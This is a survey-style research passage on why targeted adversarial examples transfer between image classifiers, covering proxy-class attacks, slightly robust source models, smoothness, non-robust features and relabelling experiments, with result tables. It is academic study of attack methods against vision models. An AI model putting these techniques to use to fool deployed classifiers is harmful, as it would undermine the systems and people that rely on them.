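Earlier fine-tuning methods kept only the last image. The paper reports that the images tend to circle the edge of a region where the target's logit is high on other models. Its method therefore takes a weighted average of the images from ten steps, with each image counting 0.8 times as much as the next. The average lies nearer the middle of the region.

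The table gives targeted transfer rates, in percent, for random target classes and a budget of 16. The intermediate-level attack, an older method, pushes the activations further in the direction that the original attack moved them.

| Source → destination | Original loss | No fine-tuning | Intermediate-level attack | Weighted activations | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 11.3 | 27.6 | 34.8 | 50.3 |
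| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | Logit loss | 37.1 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 3.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | Logit loss | 9.1 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | Logit loss | 11.6 | 12.8 | 15.1 | 15.5 |

The attacks without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps and the others ran for 160 before fine-tuning, so the gains do not come from a longer initial attack. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, fine-tuning shrinks the difference between the two losses from 26 percentage points to 3. A cross-entropy attack on that pair therefore ends close to an image that transfers well, and a few steps guided by other activations are enough to find it. When VGG-16 is the source, the difference is still 9 points after fine-tuning.

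### Models with no labels in common

Targeted transfer attacks normally assume that the source and destination models both have the target class among their labels. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have …*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues dropped that assumption. They split 30 broad groups of ImageNet classes into two sets of 15, trained source models on one set and destination models on the other, and tried to make the destination models output classes that the source models had never learned.

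The attack works through a proxy class. The attacker must first query the destination model with unaltered pictures from each of the source models' classes, but needs only its predicted labels. If the model labels many pictures of small vehicles "large vehicle", then "small vehicle" is a promising proxy for "large vehicle". The attacker then runs a targeted attack towards the proxy on the source models.

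The table compares proxies for the same two target classes. Each cell gives the rate of any error, then the rate of target-class hits, both in percent and averaged over six destination networks. The attacks used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together as sources, with ten steps and a budget of 16.

| Target class | Proxy class | Momentum, output layer | Feature distribution, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
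| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3 / 6.2 | 75.8 / 65.3 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2 / 1.1 | 59.9 / 2.1 |
| Beetle | Insect | 29.6 / 8.1 | 68.0 / 32.0 |
| Beetle | Spider | 24.5 / 2.5 | 45.9 / 5.7 |

With the feature attack, changing the proxy for "large vehicle" from "small vehicle" to "boat" cut the targeted rate from 65.3% to 2.1%, but the error rate was still 59.9%. If those errors had spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, about 4% of images would have landed in the target class, more than the 2.1% that did. The boat features therefore disrupted the destination model's answer without steering it towards "large vehicle". This is unusually direct evidence that causing any error and causing a chosen one depend on different things, because the target class and the destination models are the same in both cases.

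Boats were among the strongest matches for "large vehicle" in the destination models' predictions on clean images, so a strong match there is not enough for targeted transfer. The targeted rate also depends on the image being attacked. With "lizard" as the proxy for "snake", it was 84% for images of monkeys but 32% for images of clothing.

A larger test transferred attacks from ImageNet classifiers to networks trained on Places365, a scene dataset with 365 classes. The feature attack's targeted success rate was 80.8% for "shoe shop", a class in both datasets. It was 59.5% for "campsite", with "mountain tent" as the proxy, and only 6.6% for "hot spring", with "geyser" as the proxy. The error rate was at least 75% for all 20 pairs of target and proxy.

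In all these tests, the feature attack did far better than the momentum attack on the output layer. This fits the argument that the source model's exact class boundaries are useless when the destination model has different classes. But Inkawhich and colleagues again used the ten-step momentum attack without input randomisation, and they did not test the logit loss with several hundred steps.

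## Experiments that change how the source model was trained

An attacker who trains the source model can also choose how to train it. One option is adversarial training, which engineers developed as a defence. For each training image x, the program first attacks the current network to find a small perturbation δ that raises the loss. It then updates the weights on the perturbed image, with the correct label y. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over the training data of

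max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r of J_θ(x + δ, y)

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The limit r is the robustness parameter. At r = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger r makes the network resist larger perturbations.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) studied how the source model affects targeted transfer by running the same attack on ten ResNet-50 networks with robustness parameters from 0 to 5. The attack ran for 300 steps with the logit loss, momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing, at a perturbation budget of 16. They used 1,000 test images, each from a different class, and randomly assigned each class as the target for exactly one image.

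The networks that worked best were only very slightly robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, r = 0.1 allows a root mean square change of about 0.07 on the 0–255 scale. The attack could change every value by 16, more than 200 times as much.

The table gives targeted transfer rates in percent. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It classifies a picture by choosing the class name whose encoding is closest to the picture's.

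| Loss | r | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 40.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 59.4 | 50.8 | 78.8 | 41.1 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit loss | 0 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 77.9 | 39.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Logit loss | 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
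| Logit loss | 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 67.0 | 53.6 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

With the logit loss, raising r from 0 to 0.1 increased the average success rate across the paper's eight convolutional destination models from 43% to 73%. The gain was smallest on DenseNet-121, where examples from the ordinary source model already transferred well.

Comparisons within a column are more reliable than the absolute rates. Zhao and colleagues measured a rate of only 9.4% from an ordinary ResNet-50 to Inception v3 with the same loss, budget and number of steps, compared with 43.6% here. Springer and colleagues' random resizing also crops and flips the image, which may explain much of the difference.

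The choice of loss mattered less with a more robust source. At r = 1, cross-entropy did better than the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional networks. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, which may help cross-entropy the same way that dividing the logits by a temperature does.

### The best amount of robustness

Targeted transfer to every convolutional network peaked at about r = 0.1, while transfer to transformers peaked with a somewhat more robust source. Springer and colleagues suggest that a network trained with a large r ignores many of the patterns that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it leaves those patterns unchanged.

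The researchers also tested five destination networks that had been adversarially trained with r = 3. Examples from the ordinary source did not transfer to these networks, and the success rate rose substantially as the source became more robust. The best source therefore depends on the destination, and these results count against the explanation that the decline occurs because attacks on very robust networks are weak.

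### Matching one picture's representation to another's

When a targeted example transfers, the two networks may share many features, or they may share just a few that are easy to change. To find out which, Springer and colleagues targeted the source model's whole representation (its penultimate-layer activations) instead of a class.

They took a picture x and a picture y₀ from a different class, then changed y₀ within the usual budget of 16 to lower

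‖φ_S(x) − φ_S(y₀ + δ)‖₂

where φ_S is the source model's representation. Next they passed x and the altered picture through a destination model and measured the cosine similarity between its two representations. If both models respond to the same patterns, two pictures that produce similar activations in the source should also do so in the destination. With ten pictures as x and 990 as y₀, each source model gave 9,900 pairs.

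| Destination | r = 0 | r = 0.03 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

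As r increases, the similarity rises and then falls, much as targeted transfer does, and it also peaks later for the transformers. This is the main evidence that adversarial examples from slightly robust source models transfer the target class better because they transfer features better.

The values are hard to compare between rows because two unrelated pictures can have a cosine well above zero if most activations are positive, and the paper gives no figure for unaltered pairs. CLIP's value is 0.529 with the ordinary source, yet the targeted attack from that source reached the target class on CLIP for only 0.4% of images. The highest value for ViT is 0.206, far from 1, so most of its representation did not follow the source's.

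The same test on CIFAR-10 gave smaller gains. VGG-16 rose from 0.736 with an ordinary source to 0.749 with the best source, and ViT rose from 0.269 to 0.375. All ten destinations, including ViT and CLIP, peaked at r = 0.03 or 0.05, so transformers don't always need a more robust source than convolutional networks do.

### Few shared features or many

Springer and colleagues conclude that two ordinary networks may share few features, even when both are convolutional, while a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested. On this view, a targeted example made on an ordinary source network relies on a few easily changed features that the destination network may lack.

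Their earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), suggests why this might happen. It builds on the theory that networks learn non-robust features, which predict the class but which a small perturbation can flip. A network might recognise dogs by the texture of the nose, or by any of several other small details that work equally well, so two networks can be equally accurate while relying on different details. The larger pattern of a whole dog contains all of these details, so a network that has learned it should share features with both networks.

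The earlier paper also tested this without a perturbation budget. The researchers started from a random CIFAR-10 picture and changed it until its representation in one network matched that of a second picture. They gave the result the second picture's label and had a separately trained ordinary network classify it. Accuracy was 58.3% when the first network was also ordinary, 83.7% when it had r = 1/32, and 56.3% when it had r = 1. A slightly robust network's features were therefore much more useful to the ordinary network than those of another ordinary network.

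The claim about ordinary networks has less support than the claim about slightly robust ones. The only ordinary source in the ImageNet experiments was a ResNet-50, so the experiments show how much a ResNet-50 has in common with other networks, but not how much those networks have in common with each other. Repeating the representation test with ordinary VGG, DenseNet and transformer sources would provide the missing evidence.

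### Smoother source models

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation, based on the model's smoothness. A model is smoother when its loss curves less sharply around an image, as measured by the largest eigenvalue σ of the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of a smoother model changes less as the image changes, so a direction that works at the clean image keeps working farther from it.

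Adversarial training makes a model smoother. Near a minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of size r raises the loss by about ½σr², where σ is the largest curvature of the loss, so training against such perturbations penalises σ. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that as r increased, σ dropped steeply and then levelled off, while the cosine similarity between the source and destination models' gradients declined gradually. Transfer would then improve while the gain in smoothness outweighed the drop in similarity, and worsen once smoothness stopped improving and similarity kept falling.

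To test this, they trained source models in several other ways:

- **CutMix** pastes part of one training picture into another and mixes their labels.
- **Label smoothing** moves some of the correct class's probability in the training label to the other classes.
- **Input gradient regularisation** adds the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image to the training loss.
- **Sharpness-aware minimisation** (SAM) looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.
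- **Jacobian regularisation** penalises the gradients of the logits with respect to the image.

The table shows how often adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent transfer to VGG-16. Each cell gives the untargeted rate, then the targeted rate, in percent. The source models are ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. CutMix and label smoothing are at their weakest tested settings.

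| Source training | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNette, budget 8 | ImageNette, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 / 32.7 | 28.7 / 10.4 | 61.7 / 33.6 |
| CutMix | 37.6 / 8.3 | 16.5 / 2.3 | 35.8 / 6.5 |
| Label smoothing | 44.8 / 9.0 | 13.2 / 1.6 | 27.6 / 4.0 |
| Adversarial training | 82.7 / 52.4 | 52.1 / 22.5 | 96.5 / 84.7 |
| Input gradient regularisation | 93.2 / 62.8 | 62.5 / 33.6 | 94.7 / 84.5 |
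| SAM | 94.1 / 65.7 | 58.7 / 28.1 | 91.4 / 76.0 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 96.6 / 77.6 | 76.6 / 50.0 | 96.7 / 88.7 |

Input gradient regularisation is the best evidence that smoothness itself helps. On CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled targeted transfer to VGG-16, although the average cosine similarity between the source model's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG-16 hardly changed (0.139, compared with 0.141 for ordinary training).

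But smoothness alone does not ensure good transfer. Label smoothing also made the models smoother, but it reduced that cosine to 0.047 and made transfer much worse. SAM made models less smooth than input gradient regularisation did, but its targeted transfer was higher in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and lower in 10 of 12 on ImageNette. Across all the training methods, smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer success, depending on the destination and the budget.

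The representation test cannot distinguish between shared features and smoothness as explanations. Its altered images come from an iterative attack on the source model, and a smoother source would improve that attack too. The two explanations also overlap, because a network whose loss changes little when the image changes slightly is, by definition, slightly robust.

Comparing how networks respond to unaltered pictures avoids this problem. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that robust networks had more similar representations on ImageNet, but that on other datasets similarity for unaltered pictures did not follow this trend. A second measure, called mechanistic similarity in the paper, did rise with robustness on every dataset. On ImageNet, representations also scored as more similar on some measures for pictures on which two networks disagreed than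 for those on which they agreed. Similar representations are therefore an unreliable sign that two networks will agree. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about transfer from a slightly robust network to an ordinary one.

### Gains for untargeted attacks

Slight robustness also helps untargeted attacks, but apparently less than it helps targeted ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 with plain projected gradient descent. Both worked best with a source model trained at about r = 1/16. The untargeted attack improved slightly, while the targeted attack went from largely ineffective to far more successful. The error rate also rose in their later ImageNet experiments, but those "untargeted" results count any error caused by the targeted examples.

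Results from Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that much of this difference comes from the rates' starting levels. On ImageNette at a budget of 16, adversarial training of the source model raised the untargeted rate by 35 percentage points and the targeted rate by 51. At a budget of 8, the untargeted rate had more room to rise and gained more, 23 points compared with 12 for the targeted rate.

Comparing odds (successes divided by failures) accounts for the different starting points. At a budget of 8, adversarial training multiplied the odds of untargeted success by 2.7 and of targeted success by 2.5. At 16, the factors were 17 and 11. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.9 and 2.3. By this measure, slight robustness makes perturbations transfer better in general and does not favour targeted attacks. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so its targets are much easier to reach than a random ImageNet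 class.

Training the source model with CutMix or label smoothing also affects transfer, but in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10, CutMix roughly halved the untargeted transfer rate but cut the targeted rate to a quarter of its original value. A study using source models trained this way would therefore find a wider relative gap between the two rates, even with the same attack.

### More visible target patterns

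Slightly robust sources might also help because their perturbations show the target object more clearly, like the birds in Zeng and colleagues' "chickadee" perturbations. Springer and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to 16 for every source in their main comparison, but the changes from a robust source could still form a clearer picture.

Transfer to ordinary convolutional networks falls after r = 0.1, even though the source network becomes more robust as r rises and relies more on patterns that people can recognise. This suggests that visibility is not the whole explanation. It could matter more for the adversarially trained destinations and for CLIP, where the transfer rate with the logit loss more than doubled between r = 0.1 and r = 1. Asking people to name the target class from perturbations made on each source would test the role of visibility directly.

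### Later results on transformers

Weng, Luo and Li independently confirmed the benefit of a slightly robust ResNet-50 in their tests of calibrated losses. Their most elaborate attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 4.5% on ViT, whereas Springer and colleagues reached 33.4% with a slightly robust source and the plain logit loss. The two papers may have used different versions of ViT, but the difference is large enough to suggest that source training matters more for transfer to ViT than refinements to the attack. Similarly, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, plain projected gradient descent on their best source outperformed attacks with momentum and random resizing on an ordinary source.

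Other changes to a convolutional source improve transfer to transformers. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) replaces the source's single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 8, this raised the success rate over the plain iterative attack from 4.7% to 21.7% on ViT-B, from 5.9% to 43.5% on DeiT-B and from 5.2% to 21.8% on Swin-B. These rates probably count any error, so they don't establish how often a chosen class would transfer.

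## Experiments on whether models share the features that an attack uses

Targeted examples transfer better from slightly robust source networks, and between speech recognisers with self-supervised pretraining. In both cases, researchers suggested that the models had learned more features in common. This explanation relies on the inference that if two independently trained models assign a perturbed image to the same wrong class, which the attacker chose in advance, the perturbation probably contains a feature that both models use as evidence for that class.

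Coincidence poorly explains the targeted transfer that does occur. Even if every image fooled the destination model and the errors were spread evenly over the wrong ImageNet classes, only 0.1% of the images would be assigned the target class. Liu and colleagues averaged 1.6% with single source networks.

Untargeted transfer is weaker evidence of shared features, because two models can both misclassify an image but give it different labels, such as "Egyptian cat" and "jigsaw puzzle". Tramèr and colleagues found that two models' boundaries tend to lie close together even in directions unrelated to any attack. A shared error may therefore show only that both models stop recognising the true class at about the same distance from the image.

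### Useful features that a small change can flip

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed the theory of non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

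E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.6 for a faint texture, and a permitted perturbation can lower it by 1 on every image. The worst-case average is then −0.4, so an attacker can make the texture indicate the wrong class.

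Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that people cannot see. Networks trained on similar data should therefore learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that flips one of these features should affect every network that uses it.

To test whether perturbations really contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the perturbation was the main clue to the correct use of each label:

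1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images.
2. Assign each training image a target class t, and run a 100-step targeted attack on that network.
3. Label the altered image t, so that a picture of a cat might have the label "ship".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images alone, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

The perturbations were tiny. On CIFAR-10, the root mean square change was at most about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale.

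The researchers chose the target classes in two ways. In the random scheme, the new label is unrelated to the object in the picture. In the deterministic scheme, each image gets the class that follows its own in the list, so all cats are labeled "deer". The visible object then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would classify clean cats as "deer" and get almost every test image wrong.

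The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in percent. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, deterministic targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score about 10%. The network trained under the deterministic scheme agreed with the true labels on 43.7% of test images and with the shifted labels on 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. When the researchers computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, and the new network agreed with the true labels on 5.8% of test images and with the shifted labels on 65.5%. Such small perturbations cannot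 flip the features that a robust network uses, so the new network could learn little from them.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the deterministic set made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred to an ordinary network of the same architecture. The pattern also held for targeted examples when the researchers counted a transfer only if the second network chose the target class. With only five architectures, though, the trend could partly reflect another difference between them, such as how well each learns from any unusual data.

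### Leaked features and leaked labels

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that a small perturbation can also contain traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially unrelated to the label. An attack that always shifts the feature towards the assigned class creates a weak correlation, which a new network can learn from.

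Goh measured this with a linear classifier that used only ten features, all provably resistant to small perturbations. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random set, and 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the deterministic set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than the comparison suggests, but this does not affect the deterministic result.

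Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without perturbing any images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, relabelled the 50,000 training images with its predictions, and kept the 18,768 that it had labelled incorrectly. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of clean test images correctly. In another test, a new network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled as digits classified real digits with 91% accuracy.

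Wallace concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the model that produced them, so the relabelling experiment indirectly copies that model. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that their experiments work across architectures, so the new network can copy only features, not weights. The two positions are close on whether models can share features. But Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from mislabelled images without any adversarial perturbation.

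### Targeted examples that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built targeted examples that exploit flaws in one particular network. The attack lowers

J_S(x′, t) + (1/10) · (J₁(x′, y) + … + J₁₀(x′, y))

The first term pushes the source model S towards predicting the target class t, while the second keeps ten other networks predicting the true class y. All 11 were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Nakkiran then tested the examples on new ResNet-18 networks not used in the attack, and repeated the deterministic relabelling experiment with these examples.

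All figures in the table are percentages. The larger budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values to 2.5, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Attack | Target class on source | Target class on new network | Accuracy after relabelling, true labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 255 per pixel value | Standard | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
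| 8 out of 255 per pixel value | Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| 2.5 in total | Standard | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| 2.5 in total | Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

At the first budget, changing only the perturbation lowered the targeted transfer rate from 52.1% to 0.8%. The networks had the same architecture and training data in both cases. Nakkiran concludes that the standard attack finds features, but that "bugs" are also abundant.

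Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argue that the experiment strengthens the evidence for a link between features and transfer, because models also learned nothing useful from training on the perturbations that did not transfer. Nakkiran's examples closely fit the trend that Engstrom and colleagues found across five architectures.

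The second term of Nakkiran's loss may exaggerate how little a new network learns from these perturbations. The term suppresses target features that other networks use, but it also rewards stronger evidence for the true class. In the deterministic scheme, this makes the shifted labels easier to learn and pushes accuracy on the true labels below chance. Choosing targets at random avoids the problem. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 11.3% accuracy with Nakkiran's method, compared with 62.0% with the standard attack. The non-transferable perturbations therefore seem to contain almost nothing that a new network can use.

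Nakkiran's results for the standard attack also qualify the original finding. At a budget of 8 per pixel value, the new network agreed more often with the shifted labels than with the true ones, so networks don't always rely more on non-robust features than on the visible objects when the two conflict.

Nakkiran considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all natural data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits odd cases, such as a useful robust feature combined with useless noise. They argue that their experiments rule these cases out, because a network that learned such a combination from the deterministic set would link the robust part to the wrong label and fail on clean images.

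Nakkiran made a toy problem of nearly black and nearly white images, with 10% of the labels wrong, to show that bugs can arise without non-robust features. A simple linear classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. A ResNet-18 that had memorised almost all the training labels failed on nearly every test image after changes of 0.01, but it was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

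### When two models make the same mistake

The relabelling experiments explain how a chosen class can transfer, but they don't explain why the destination model often makes a different error instead. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) sorted the examples that fooled a source model into three groups, according to whether the destination model classified them correctly, made the same mistake or made a different one.

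On three ten-class datasets, the adversarial examples tended to cause the same mistake in both models, especially when the models had similar decision boundaries. But different mistakes occurred even between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. The share of different mistakes did not fall as the perturbations grew, as it should have if they happened only because the perturbation was too weak to reach the source model's wrong class on the second model.

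Waseda and colleagues propose that one image can contain non-robust features of two classes, and that models give these features different weights. To test this, they perturbed each image to lower

J₁(x′, t₁) + J₂(x′, t₂)

where the first loss belongs to one network and the second to another, and t₁ and t₂ are random classes. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another ten-class photograph collection, more than 90% of the images sent the two networks to their separate targets. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, 60% did.

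The researchers then relabelled the same images, once with t₁ and once with t₂, and trained new networks on each version. For CIFAR-10 images made with ResNet-18 and VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 53.9% accuracy on clean images after training with ResNet-18's targets (t₁) and 71.0% after training with VGG-16's targets (t₂). The same images therefore contained useful features of both target classes.

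In one exception, a new ResNet-18 scored only 10.2% after training on VGG-16's targets, while the other 19 results range from 24% to 83%. The same architecture scored 51.3% after training on ResNet-18's targets. The paper counts the 10.2% result as above chance, although chance is 10%. The training run may have failed, or VGG-16 may use features that ResNet-18 does not learn easily.

The attack deliberately planted features of two classes, so the experiment shows that different mistakes can arise this way, but not how often they do in ordinary attacks. The targets were also random, so the leakage that Goh described could have occurred. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

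They also used the theory to explain why ensemble attacks help. A perturbation that has to work on several networks should rely more on features that all of them use. The table gives the results of two targeted ten-step attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, built on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG-16.

| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
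| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Different mistakes | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |

The rise in same mistakes supports the theory better than the fall in different mistakes, from 250 to 216, that Waseda and colleagues cite. With the ensemble attack, same mistakes rose from 9.3% to 28.0% of the images that fooled ResNet-18, and from 63% to 80% of VGG-16's errors on those images. The ensemble attack also fooled ResNet-18 on far fewer images, so different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2% of those images even though their number fell.

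In a test on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, untargeted examples caused two networks to make the same mistake at a high rate. Targeted examples did so less often, though still above the 1% of errors that random directions would produce. An untargeted attack can move towards whichever wrong class has features that are easy to reach, and those features may also be easy to reach in other networks. A targeted attack has to use the features of its assigned class, even if the two networks recognise that class differently.

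Very small perturbations seem to rely on even more specific weaknesses. Attacks that made the smallest change that worked hardly transferred between networks. They failed even on an earlier version of the source network, saved after 80 of its 100 passes through the training data.

### Target patterns that people can see

The features that two models share can be visible to people. Zhao and colleagues saw traces of target objects in perturbations of unlimited size, which led them to try universal perturbations, in which one pattern has to work on many pictures. They computed the patterns from a plain grey image, without any training data. These patterns produced the target class on 65.9% of test images for VGG-16 but on only 4.7% for Inception v3.

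A pattern that works on hundreds of unrelated pictures behaves like a feature of the target class. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when a targeted universal perturbation is added to pictures, the pictures themselves act like noise. However, a pattern that works on many pictures may still fail on other models. The low rate for Inception v3 fits its poor results in other transfer tests.

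*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) similarly treats transfer as a sign that perturbations may carry information about the target class. The paper argues that perturbations with human-meaningful features contain true feature information, which should bring them closer to fooling people as well.

This evidence is compatible with the relabelling experiments, partly because the perturbations differ in size. The usual budget of 16 allows a root mean square change about seven times as large as in the CIFAR-10 relabelling experiment, which leaves much more room for visible patterns.

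### Entangled features and "bugs"

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer and colleagues argued that robust and non-robust features are entangled because a network can build a robust feature out of many non-robust ones. For example, the pattern of a whole dog includes the texture of its nose. If so, an attack that draws part of a dog would change both kinds of feature, and a second network could respond to either.

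Crawford and colleagues found indirect support for this in a training set that was supposed to contain only robust features. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they changed images until their representations in an adversarially trained network matched those of other training images. They then trained an ordinary network on the changed images. Against small attacks, with a budget of 3 out of 255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At a budget of 8, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network's was 61.6%.

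Most of the successful attacks at that budget also changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same set. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had learned non-robust features again, even though the images were chosen to exclude them. This would be expected if the two kinds of features are entangled, because images of robust features would then also contain non-robust ones.

Their main contribution is a score that separates perturbations that use features of the data from bugs in a single network. They train four more networks in the same way from different starting weights, average their outputs as f̄, and compute

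score = JS( f̄(x), f̄(x′) ) / (average JS for clean images of the two classes)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the other networks, so it probably exploits a bug. A score of 1 means it affects them as much as replacing the picture with a clean one from the other class would.

In targeted attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, 39.6% of successful examples scored below 0.1 at a perturbation budget of 3, compared with 14.5% at a budget of 5 and 0.2% at 8. Bugs therefore seem to need smaller perturbations than features do, which fits the fact that attacks that make the smallest possible change transfer poorly.

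Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to finished examples. Standard targeted examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the true class 85.7% of the time. This supports the overfitting explanation for why input randomisation helps.

Training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) reduced the share of low scores at a budget of 3 from 39.6% to 16.2%. It didn't make the learned features more robust, since the average perturbation needed to manipulate them was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. SAM might therefore improve a source model by removing bugs that an attack would exploit.

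That can't fully explain SAM's benefit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that SAM doubled targeted transfer from ResNet-18 to VGG-16 at a budget of 8, yet by this score an ordinary network's examples contain almost no bugs at that budget. The score counts any large change in the other networks' outputs, so an example that makes them all predict a third class still counts as using features. It also compares networks with the same architecture, which probably share features that VGG-16 lacks.

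### Inferences from success and failure

When an attacker assigns targets at random and a second model classifies most of the examples as their targets, both models must be responding to something in the perturbation that counts towards the target class, though not necessarily the same thing. For example, a perturbation towards "school bus" could contain a texture that one model uses and a colour pattern that the other uses. This is more likely with an ensemble attack, which can add a separate feature for each source model, than with a single-source attack, which adds only the features its source model responds to and any others entangled with them.

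The relabelling results make it unlikely that attacks transfer mainly because networks trained on the same pictures learn the same quirks of those pictures. The networks trained on relabelled pictures classified many unseen images correctly. The one trained on the deterministic CIFAR-10 set also reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose pictures differ somewhat from the originals.

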